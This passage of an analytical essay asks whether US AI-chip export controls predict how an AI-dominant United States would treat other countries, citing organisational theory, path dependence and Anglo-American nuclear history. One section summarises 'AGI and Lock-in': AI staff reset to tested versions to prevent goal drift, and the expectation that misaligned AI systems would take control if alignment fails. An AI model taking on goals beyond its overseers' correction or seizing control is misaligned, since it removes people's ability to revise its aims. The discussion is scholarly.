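The political scientist Raymond Tanter objected in *International System And Foreign Policy Approaches* (1972) that Allison's rule does not explain anything, because knowing that an organisation did something before does not tell us why it does it now. He thought a model of how organisations learn might explain why they sometimes repeat a pattern and sometimes depart from it.

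Suppose one agency refuses chip licences because its officials fear Chinese weapons, and another refuses them out of habit. Allison's rule predicts that both will refuse again next year, and it will probably be right. But if the United States became a hegemon so strong that its officials no longer feared Chinese weapons, only the first agency would have a reason to stop. An observer who knows only that both agencies refused last year cannot tell which one that is.

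Tanter studied the conflict over Berlin between May and December 1961. He measured how hostile the acts of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were from day to day, and asked whether each alliance's behaviour followed its own previous acts or its opponent's. During the crisis itself, reaction to the Warsaw Pact seemed to explain NATO's behaviour better than NATO's own previous acts did. This suggests that a government's past conduct is a poorer guide to its behaviour when a rival is pressing it hard. The study covers days rather than decades, so it offers only a hint about export controls.

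A further criticism concerns the prediction itself. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, praise Allison's work on routines as pioneering, but deny that organisations with simple rules must behave in simple and predictable ways. One of their examples is a rule that turns this period's value, *x*, into the next:

next value = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the values never settle down. Each value depends only on the one before it but is usually not close to it.

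Their model of learning is closer to how an office might work. An official has two options, each of which sometimes succeeds. The official becomes more inclined to repeat an option after it succeeds and less inclined after it fails. If the options succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, and successes and failures have equally strong effects, then in the long run the official chooses the first option this share of the time:

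(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)]

Suppose that restricting chip sales works out well 80% of the time and allowing them works out well 60% of the time. An official who keeps a policy after a success and switches after a failure will restrict sales about two-thirds of the time and allow them one-third of the time, and will keep switching even though nothing else has changed. An observer who saw reversals like those over the H20 chip might conclude that the government's aims had shifted when it was only responding to how its last decision turned out.

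Bendor and Hammond also point out that an organisation with many rules can be hard to predict because several may apply to the same case. A judge follows precedent, but observers may not know which one the judge will choose. Export officials have a similar choice when a chip order might help a friendly country's hospitals but the chips might also end up in China.

Even where Allison's prediction is reliable for one year, it becomes less reliable over many. If a policy has a 90% chance each year of surviving in much the same form, it has a 66% chance of surviving four years and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Small annual changes can also add up to a large one. Routine is therefore most useful as evidence about a hegemon if it becomes dominant soon, which is also when the objection about new leaders is weakest.

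### Porter on American strategy after the Cold War

Patrick Porter, a scholar of international security at the University of Birmingham, gives the best-known defence of the claim about people and beliefs. In *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed*, Porter (2018) asks why the United States kept roughly the same strategy after its main rival collapsed. He calls the strategy "primacy", which means keeping the strongest armed forces, dominating key regions, containing and reassuring allies, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and opening foreign markets to American business.

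Porter accepts that American wealth and military strength make primacy possible. But he thinks the habits of the foreign policy establishment, sometimes called the "Blob", make it seem the natural choice. Its members move between government, universities, think tanks and companies, and they provide the expertise presidents need. Allies who want American protection also support the establishment. As a result, he argues, officials debate how to carry out primacy but hardly consider a more restrained strategy, even after the Iraq war and the financial crisis of 2008.

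Porter's two test cases are Bill Clinton's presidency and Donald Trump's first year. Both men promised change and took office when conditions seemed to favour it, but Porter argues that the establishment preserved the fundamentals in both cases. He wrote more about Trump later in 2018, in War on the Rocks' *Crisis and Conviction*. Trump wanted to withdraw troops from Afghanistan, South Korea and Syria, but his advisers persuaded him not to. Trump's government armed Ukraine and expanded sanctions on Russia despite his friendly words about Vladimir Putin. When he fell out with officials who believed in primacy, he replaced them with others who did too, because few experienced Republicans thought differently. Porter acknowledged that Trump's trade wars and protectionism departed from his predecessors' policies.

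Hal Brands, a historian of American strategy, thought at the time that Trump was escaping these constraints as the influence of his defence secretary, Jim Mattis, declined. Porter replied that none of the policies he had listed had lapsed. The dispute also continued in the journal *International Security*, where Peter Feaver and Brands wrote one response to Porter's article and Rebecca Lissner wrote another (Feaver, Brands and colleagues 2019, *Correspondence*).

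Porter's thesis is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that each president considered primacy and judged it worth keeping. A very strong state may want to stay strong, as offensive realists would expect, whether or not its officials share the same habits. The Iraq war and the financial crisis are evidence of habit only if a president without these habits would have responded to them by giving up primacy. Such a president could instead have concluded that invading Iraq was a mistake but that dominating the Gulf was still useful. Two cases are also a small sample, and because Porter looks for continuity in broad fundamentals, he can count large policy changes as changes in detail.

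According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the scholar Stephen Walt argues that the establishment rejects a more restrained strategy because its members would lose influence and comfortable posts. Officials with this motive would have reason to defend a policy even after the danger that justified it had passed, whereas those who sincerely feared the danger might then give the policy up.

Porter thinks strategy can change when a shock large enough to discredit existing policy coincides with a president willing to accept the political damage of replacing it. In 2018 he suggested that a second Trump term might provide both. A re-elected Trump would have more political capital and would not have to worry about another election. If a crisis of war and debt also occurred, he might withdraw from NATO or the Gulf. Porter's precedent was Britain, which gave up its empire after the Second World War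 and the Suez crisis had exposed its weakness.

Trump's second term began in 2025, four years later than Porter had imagined. About a year into it, Brookings' *Is Trump a unique commander in chief* found that most of his ideas and policies on grand strategy and defence had antecedents in the choices of earlier presidents and Congress, even though he made decisions in a very personal way. This supports Porter only weakly, because American presidents and congresses have tried so many things over eighty years that almost any policy has an antecedent. A president can also combine old ideas into a new strategy.

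If AI made the United States dominant, the shock would differ from those Porter has in mind, such as the Wall Street Crash and Pearl Harbor, which discredited what the government had been doing. Winning an AI race would make the policies behind it look successful, and the officials who had argued for export controls would gain authority. On Porter's account, dominance should therefore entrench those officials' habits.

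Porter's account of primacy includes both opening markets to American business and keeping the strongest armed forces, and for advanced chips these goals conflict. An official who wants American companies to supply the world's data centres and an official who wants the largest possible lead over China can both appeal to this tradition. The reversals over the H20 and H200 chips could reflect that conflict rather than a change in the establishment's beliefs. The persistence of primacy therefore makes it likely that Washington would keep trying to stay ahead, but it is a weaker guide to whether Washington would do so by selling its technology or by withholding it.

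### How easily a government can undo a control

How long a control lasts also depends on its legal form. A statute, a regulation, a licence and a negotiated deal may all keep the same chip out of the same country today, but a new president could undo some of them almost immediately.

| Form | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The 1998 law on satellite exports | Congress, with the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber |
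| Regulation | The AI Diffusion Rule | The administration, by issuing a new rule or ceasing to enforce the old one |
| Licence | Approvals for H200 sales | Licensing officials, who can treat the next application differently |
| Negotiated deal | The 25% share of H200 proceeds | Either side, by walking away |

In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the annual defence act to classify commercial communications satellites as munitions. Exporters then had to follow the same rules as sellers of missiles and fighter jets. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the law, describes how foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts, which damaged the industry the law was meant to protect. Presidents could not move satellites back to the milder rules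 until Congress restored that power in the defence act for 2013, fourteen years after removing it.

A regulation is much easier to change than a statute. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule by announcing that it would not enforce it, and BIS put the November 2026 rule into force before the public had commented. But the power to make such rules comes from a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so after one administration withdraws a regulation, its successors can still issue another.

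Licensing allows even quicker changes. Under the November rule, BIS can require a licence by informing a company that particular chips might reach a restricted data centre (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Officials can also tighten or loosen a licence requirement by changing the presumption they apply to applications. For the H200, they moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the next administration could reverse that without congressional approval.

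Members of Congress found out how little they could do about export licences without passing a law. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, urged the Commerce Department to review Nvidia's licences for China. Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns* reports that, according to the senators, Nvidia later received permission to ship hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

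A deal is the least durable form of policy because it needs the continuing consent of both sides. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China, so Washington currently earns nothing from its 25% share. If a future hegemon promised to share AI's benefits through such a deal, the countries that relied on it would have no law to appeal to. But a statute excluding them would remain in force until Congress changed it.

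### The bills before Congress

Until now, Congress has left the details of the chip controls to the executive branch. Three bills attached to the annual defence act would change this. The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China, the Chip Security Act covers chip tracking, and the Match Act covers allies' chipmaking equipment.

A similar attempt failed in 2025. Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before their makers could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and the bill lost its place in the defence act, according to Eastland.

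Banks tried again with AI Overwatch, and by July 2026 he had secured its inclusion in the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The prospects of all three bills improved in November, when reports appeared that Chinese intelligence might have targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, through a personal relationship. Investigators have not established that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that company secrets leaked, and Beijing rejects the allegation. The Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, and their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the measures in the final act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had contributed language on overseas data centres to AI Overwatch but had not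 endorsed the bills.

By early December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the bills in the final text of the defence act. Negotiators had changed the bills little, but had softened the Match Act so that companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, could still service equipment in China with American permission. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the bills were likely to become law, but the White House could still press for changes.

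The bills would make exclusion more durable to different degrees. The Match Act would require the administration to impose controls after a period of negotiation with allies, and the Chip Security Act would let Commerce decide how companies should track their chips. A reluctant administration could do the minimum under either bill. The ban in AI Overwatch would leave it less room, at least for the eighteen months that Eastland reports.

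A ban at a fixed level of performance also becomes more severe as chips improve. Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, a newer line than Blackwell. If Congress kept the limit where it is through two more generations, China would still be unable to buy chips that were by then three generations old. The institutional view is strongest here, because the gap would widen without anyone in Washington voting to tighten the limit.

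Both AI Overwatch and the Chip Security Act have Democratic and Republican backers, so a change in which party controls Congress or the presidency would not necessarily weaken support for them. But controls have also created organised opponents among companies that want to sell chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and Nvidia helped to defeat the 2025 bill.

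### The record from 2022 to 2026

The four years since the first controls allow a rough test of the institutional view. If routine governs the policy, most changes should be small adjustments by the agencies that run it, and a new president should make little difference.

| Date | Change | Direction | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips for China | Tighter | An agency rule, 21 months into Biden's term |
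| October 2023 | Limits on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Tighter | An agency rule closing a gap in the first one |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter, on paper | An agency rule in Biden's last week |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Tighter | A decision by the new administration |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Looser | A change of president, and protests from industry and allies |
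| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | A decision by the same administration |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | A deal that Trump announced in December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi |
| November 2026 | Rule on rented computing power | Tighter | The Treasury and the National Security Council |

Only one of the eight changes, the end of the Diffusion Rule, reversed a previous president's policy. None came from an act of Congress. The first three were agency rules, each building on earlier ones, which fits Allison's model well. From April 2025 the administration's political leaders seem to have mattered more. Within nine months they halted exports of one chip, allowed them again and then allowed exports of a better one.

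Allison's prediction can also be used to forecast that the next change will go in the same direction as the last. This rule would have been right about five of the seven changes after the first, while always guessing "tighter" would have been right about four. That is hardly evidence that the rule works, because there are so few changes and it is debatable which ones to count.

Both routine and scandal probably shaped the November rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia affair. But The National Law Review describes the rule as long-awaited, and Morrison Foerster notes that people in the industry had expected some of its provisions, though not others. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

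Despite these reversals, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, under both a Democratic and a Republican president. Neither president has allowed sales of Blackwell chips there, and Trump, who allowed the H200, has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell or Vera Rubin. The changes have affected less advanced chips, such as the H20 and the H200.

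The rules for other countries have changed more. Within two years, Malaysia went from being covered by the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system to having no country-specific licence requirement, and then to facing a new one. American bureaucratic routine alone would have given the Malaysian government little idea of what to expect next.

The core ban's persistence is weak evidence that bureaucratic routine preserved it, because realists would also predict that the ban would persist.

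The better evidence for routine is in details that no administration had much reason to choose afresh. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule under the Trump administration, it kept one of that rule's licence exceptions, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the rule that lets Washington control some foreign-made chips produced with American technology. BIS also reused its arms-embargo list in the November rule. These are the habits that Allison described, although they concern how Washington restricts chips and not whether it would want to once it was dominant.

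Routine is therefore a better guide to American conduct for some countries than for others. China can reasonably expect the next administration to withhold the newest chips, whether from habit, fear or law. Brazil can expect a licensing system, but cannot learn much from the past four years about whether that system will cover it. Neither country can learn from this record how Washington would behave without a serious rival, because American officials regarded China as one in all four years.

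## Path dependence: restrictions that shape later choices

Export controls could make later exclusion more likely even if future officials share none of the habits of those who wrote them. By the time those officials take office, China might have built its own chips and cut off minerals that American factories need. A new president who wanted to share AI would face a country that was less useful as a customer and more able to do harm. This is path dependence, in which an earlier choice makes it harder or less likely for people to depart from it later.

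### What the term means

The political scientist Paul Pierson uses "path dependence" in a narrow sense in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the benefits of staying on the path grow compared with those of leaving it. Economists call this "increasing returns". Pierson complained that scholars often use "path dependence" to mean little more than that history matters, which could include an early event that provokes a reaction in the opposite direction.

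His illustration is an urn containing one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what proportion, and the first few draws matter far more than later ones. After one red draw, the chance that the next is red is two in three. After five red draws in a row, it is six in seven.

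Pierson takes four conditions for increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and the Chinese chip industry could meet all of them. Set-up costs are large, so a company that has paid for a chip factory gains by running it for as long as possible. Engineers learn by doing, so their chips improve with each generation. Coordination effects make domestic chips more useful to everyone in China as more programmers write software for them. Finally, people back the option they expect to win, and a Chinese company that expects Washington to cut off Nvidia's chips again has a reason to learn to do without them now.

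The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets usually avoid bad paths, because investors who foresee a better long-run return will pay to reach it. Pierson replied that politics has much weaker safeguards against them. Politicians think about the next election, voters can rarely tell which policy caused a failure, and laws are often deliberately hard to change. A president who reopened chip sales to China would face criticism immediately, while any gains might come under a successor.

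But at least one participant in chip policy takes a long view. The H200 approvals followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Pierson accepts that interest groups can make politicians care about distant effects, though he doubts they do it as well as financial markets do.

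### Habit, disposition and path

An office that restricts exports out of habit might be no harder to redirect in its tenth year than in its first. With increasing returns, however, reversal becomes less likely over time. Suppose the annual chance of reversal starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year. The policy then has a 63% chance of lasting ten years and about a 60% chance of lasting indefinitely. In the earlier example, where the annual chance stayed at 10%, the policy had a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

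Path dependence is harder to tell apart from a persistent disposition. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from always tails to always heads. After five heads in a row, the chance of another is six in seven, the same as with the urn. The urn and the coin give the same probability to every possible sequence, so an observer who saw only the results could not tell which produced them. A run of restrictions could likewise come from a domineering government or from a series of choices that each made the next one more likely.

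Adding black balls to the urn changes later draws, but turning the coin over by hand does not change its bias. A new government brings a new coin but inherits the old urn, so if restrictions work like the urn, a change of president would not undo their effects.

### From one exclusion to the next

Export controls would work like the urn only if China's response to being excluded gave Washington more reason to exclude it. Recent events offer much more evidence for the early steps in that process than for the later ones.

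China is investing in substitutes and has turned down some chips that Washington was willing to sell. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Beijing had restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors, according to Financial Express. In July, Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases, but *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw this as temporary relief for companies short of chips to train their models, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

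Loosening the American rule did not restore the earlier trade, which is what path dependence would predict. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and it is unclear how much the controls added to that ambition. The H200 was also easier to refuse because leading Chinese laboratories could use better Nvidia chips outside China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*.

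China has also withheld its own inputs. In December 2024 it restricted exports to the United States, including a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), many observers saw this as retaliation for Biden's wider chip controls. China's licence requirement for seven rare earths, introduced in April 2025, was more a response to Trump's tariffs. In October 2025 Beijing went further and claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that Washington has long used the same method for semiconductors.

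Beijing has since suspended the October measures until 10 January 2027 and the ban on exports to the United States until 27 January. The licensing system for the seven rare earths remains, as does a ban on sales to American military users. China can therefore tighten its controls again quickly, but it has not done so at every opportunity. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) quotes a UBS analyst as noting that Beijing had warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with its limits on overseas data centres. The limits came into force on 19 November, but five days later Beijing extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

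Commercial ties are weakening. Even before the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, although licensed sales of that generation of chips had brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter. The same day, it announced a board committee on export controls and national security (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

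Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said demand elsewhere was strong enough for the November rule not to affect overall revenue. A company that can sell everything it makes without China has less reason to lobby for Chinese sales, so the main commercial opponent of the controls may lobby less against them. If demand elsewhere fell, Nvidia would again have more reason to lobby.

The two countries' technical standards could plausibly diverge too, and their engineers could lose touch, but this is conjecture. Their leaders are still in touch, though, since Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time in 2026.

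The last step, in which Washington finds less to gain and more to fear from sharing, is also mostly conjecture. A China with good domestic chips would buy fewer American ones and could do more with any American model it received. But the same developments can push Washington toward sharing. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and China's hold over minerals gives Washington a reason not to provoke it.

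The recent record therefore supports the claim that exclusion has made the old trade in chips harder to restore. It does not support the stronger claim that every restriction makes the next one more likely, because Washington loosened its policy several times along the way.

### Predicting without revealing

If exclusion does make later exclusion likelier, the earlier formula needs an extra term for what a restriction causes, beyond what it reveals about the present government. Let *q* be the probability that the observer gave to a restriction before seeing it, and *k* the amount by which a restriction raises the chance of later exclusion, whichever type is in power. If we read the formula as a forecast of later exclusion, then after a restriction:

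**change in forecast = carry-over factor × change in belief about the present government + (1 − *q*) × *k***

Suppose that generous and domineering governments each have a 60% chance of restricting exports, because the decision depends on factors such as lobbying and the timing of a summit. Seeing a restriction then doesn't change the observer's belief about which kind of government it is, so the first term is zero. If a restriction makes later exclusion 20 percentage points more likely, the forecast already included 12 of those points (60% of 20), and seeing the restriction adds the other 8. Seeing no restriction would lower the forecast by 12 points.

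With each change of government, a restriction becomes weaker evidence about the type in power. Its effects, however, could grow over the same period if China's factories and software make the old trade harder to restore. An observer who expects dominance to take decades should therefore worry less about the motives behind today's controls and more about the industries and laws they leave behind.

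### Would dominance reopen the choice?

Scholars of institutional development often describe long stable periods interrupted by short ones, called critical junctures, when much can change. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) define one as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they are before or afterwards. If powerful AI made the United States dominant, its leaders might have such a moment. Some of the pressures that had kept them on their earlier path would be gone. For example, a country whose AI could find replacements for the minerals it imports from China would have little to fear from a Chinese embargo.

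Whether this happens depends partly on how fast dominance arrives. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that outcomes that build up slowly do not fit the idea of a critical juncture. If the American lead grew slowly over fifteen years, officials might adjust one rule at a time and never have to reconsider the whole policy.

A shock may open one institution to change and leave another untouched. A president could reconsider American strategy towards China while BIS went on applying the same thresholds to Brazil. Even when change is possible, leaders may consider several options and return to the old one. Porter's conditions for change in American strategy are a reason to expect such a return, because winning an AI race would not discredit the policies that preceded it.

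Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that powerful people usually decide how a juncture ends. Arthur imagined an island where drivers gradually settle on one side of the road through many small chance events. But in France, officials required traffic in Paris to keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests later spread the rule across much of Europe. If dominance is a critical juncture, the views of whoever is president at the time will matter more than usual, and the effects of today's restrictions will matter less. In the formula, *k* would shrink, and the forecast would again depend mainly on type.

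Pierson acknowledges that governments can sometimes switch paths because they can order everyone to change at once, as Britain did with the metric system. He thinks this works best when switching takes few resources and the main difficulty is coordination. For a hegemon, sharing drug designs would be that kind of switch, but rebuilding a joint chip industry with China after twenty years of separation would not.

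### Could AI fix the choice for good?

AI might instead make a hegemon's choices almost impossible to reverse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that it will become feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

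An institution would first have to preserve a detailed record of its goals. People today cannot ask the framers of an old constitution what they would have thought about a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store a whole artificial mind that understood its founders' aims, and consult it about new cases. It could protect the record by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption, most of the copies would be corrupted about 0.03% of the time with three copies, and about 0.001% with five.

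The institution would then need staff who kept to those goals. Human staff have ambitions of their own, and they age, die and sometimes rebel. AI systems might do every essential job instead, and the institution could regularly restore them to a version it had already tested. When it faced a new dilemma, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. Copies that had learned less about the world could check whether the more experienced ones had drifted.

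Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, wants to keep it, and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. These systems would greatly outnumber any opponents, so the institution could watch everyone who might threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues think that only an alien civilisation, the exhaustion of resources or a cosmic catastrophe would be likely to end it.

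Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about the middle step, on which much depends. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. They argue that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of this problem, since its systems need not be superhuman and it could ban faster but less reliable competitors. If the problem proved too hard, they expect that AI systems with other goals would take control, so ordinary politics would not return.

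AI systems might also change their goals as they learn. An instruction to "keep advanced chips from hostile states" depends on what counts as advanced and hostile, which changes over time. The institution could avoid hard cases by halting research or philosophical debate, but many governments would refuse to do this. Finnveden and colleagues add that if careful reflection leads everyone to similar values, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve very different ones.

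Leaders might also not want to bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise, but they point out that such an institution could emerge gradually. A dominant government might first set out to secure a few decades of stability, perhaps because AI was causing rapid upheaval, and then find that stability easy to extend. This resembles Pierson's set-up costs, since a government that had already built the necessary institutions would need few additional resources to keep them running.

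Lock-in would keep today's restrictions from becoming even weaker evidence about future conduct, but it could not restore the strength already lost. If the United States locked in its aims after the two changes of government in the earlier example, the combined carry-over factor would stay at 0.64 while the lock-in held. Without lock-in, the factor would fall to about 0.07 after ten more changes of government.

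Those aims would belong to whoever held power at the time, and they might not resemble the ones behind the present controls. A government that restricted chips out of fear might feel safe by then and lock in a promise to share. A domineering president might follow several generous ones just before the aims became permanent. A democracy could also lock in its procedures but not its policies, so that voters could still change how it treated other countries.

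Lock-in might lead to one form of exclusion whatever the dominant power's aims. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a dominant institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength, and might also have to ban AI more capable than its own. Even a generous hegemon might therefore deny every other country the most capable AI, because otherwise it could not be sure it would remain able to keep its promises.

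## What earlier technology leaders did after withholding

Nobody has yet seen how a state with powerful AI treats other countries, but governments that led in other technologies have withheld them and then had to decide whether to continue. The United States did this with nuclear technology, encryption and satellites, and Britain did it with textile machinery.

These cases allow a rough test of the simple forecast that a state will keep withholding what it withheld while leading, even once it is dominant or the original danger has passed. If the institutional view is correct, the forecast should usually be right, even after a change of leaders, while if the realist view is correct, it should be right only as long as the circumstances behind the restriction last.

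### Atomic promises to Britain

During the Second World War, the United States hid its atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union, its ally, and shared part of the work with Britain. In January 1943 American officials decided to give British scientists only the information they could use during the war, which cut them off from much of the project.

Churchill secured better terms that summer. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), he and Roosevelt promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Scientists working in the same fields would exchange information fully. A joint committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants if they would help finish the bomb quickly. Churchill also let the American president set the terms on which Britain would share in any postwar commercial benefits.

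Roosevelt and Churchill made a second, longer-term promise at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. They agreed that "full collaboration" between their countries, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat until both agreed to end it. They also rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project with a view to international control. The text is enclosed with a 1945 letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

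The United States kept its promise on consent during the war. Minutes published by the State Department record that Britain had agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. But Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Churchill lost office in July, so both signatories were out of power within a year of the Hyde Park meeting. American officials could not find an authenticated copy of what Roosevelt had signed, so Churchill had to send them a photograph of his. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn of the wartime agreement until 1947.

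In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, and Mackenzie King of Canada, calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Talks on how to carry it out broke down within five months. Arneson explains why in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also feared that a new agreement, which they would have to register with the United Nations, might upset negotiations there on controlling the bomb. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and was now entitled to help. Truman replied that he had understood the memorandum to cover only basic science, never the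 design and operation of plants.

Congress then wrote the refusal into law. The Senate approved a bill sponsored by Brien McMahon on 1 June 1946, the House approved it on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* notes that McMahon's first version had offered some international exchange of scientific information. The final version restricted civilian as well as military data. In his memoirs, serialised as *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman recalls Attlee's fear that the bill would stop the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

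The law also contained an early form of the lead-then-share plan. One stated purpose of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) was to share information on industrial uses of atomic energy, on a reciprocal basis, "as soon as effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use could be devised. Congress set no date and kept the power to decide when the safeguards were good enough. It kept a similar condition when it rewrote the law in 1954. That text, which Casemine reproduces, is still in force. It forbids exchanges of restricted data until international safeguards exist, except under another section of the law, and eighty years after the first version, other countries still get this information only through exceptions.

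Britain gained its first exception mainly because Washington wanted Britain's uranium ore. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, so Britain built up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened talks in November 1947, and the resulting agreement of January 1948 gave Britain information in nine areas and the United States most of the available uranium. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to refuse consent to the bomb's use. Arneson admits that Washington shared less than Britain wanted, and blames the 1946 Act.

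Congress added more exceptions over the next decade. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some restricted data to go to other nations if the president approved and informed a congressional committee. The 1954 law let the president share certain military information with allies that made "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence, a phrase still in CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 42*. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. The following year Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. In practice this meant Britain, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. The United States and Britain signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958, under Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan.

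An observer who trusted the Hyde Park promise would therefore have been wrong for nearly twelve years after the 1946 Act. American conduct in January 1943 was a better guide. So was the wording of the Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt promised full exchange in science but avoided promising it in plant design, the information Truman later refused to share.

The end of the war seems to have mattered more than the change of leaders. The Hillsdale College Churchill Project describes Congress and Truman as either ignorant or dismissive of the wartime agreements. Congress did not know about them, but Truman had signed the 1945 memorandum himself and then read it narrowly. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec to pool their resources because it would produce a bomb sooner. By the autumn of 1945 the United States had the bomb and needed little from Britain except its claim on uranium. Once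 Britain had its own hydrogen bomb, withholding designs no longer prevented anything, and sharing them strengthened an ally against Moscow.

The promise to Britain came from a sitting president, so it had more authority than the proposals of Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner would again have Britain help, this time in developing AI. British officials might reasonably ask what Britain would still have that Washington needed once the work was finished.

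### The Soviet Union and the rest of the world

The United States maintained its secrecy towards the Soviet Union much better than it kept its promise to Britain. Before the Potsdam conference of July 1945, the chairman of the joint committee warned that saying nothing to Stalin and then using the bomb within weeks might seriously harm relations with him. Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. The International Churchill Society notes that Stalin had known about the British research since September 1941.

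In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations that offered to end the exclusion. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, inspect all countries and punish violations, and no great power could veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons and the destruction of existing ones to come first. Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

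Baruch's plan follows a similar order to Aschenbrenner's. The leader keeps its advantage until the rival has accepted limits, and the rival has to trust the leader to give up that advantage afterward. Moscow refused, so nobody found out whether Washington would have kept its side. Only weeks earlier, Truman had read his own memorandum to Britain narrowly, which gave Stalin little reason for confidence.

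The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of August 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested using the monopoly to force Moscow to accept international control, but Truman did not threaten a nuclear attack for this purpose. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the United States had only about ten bombs in 1946 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

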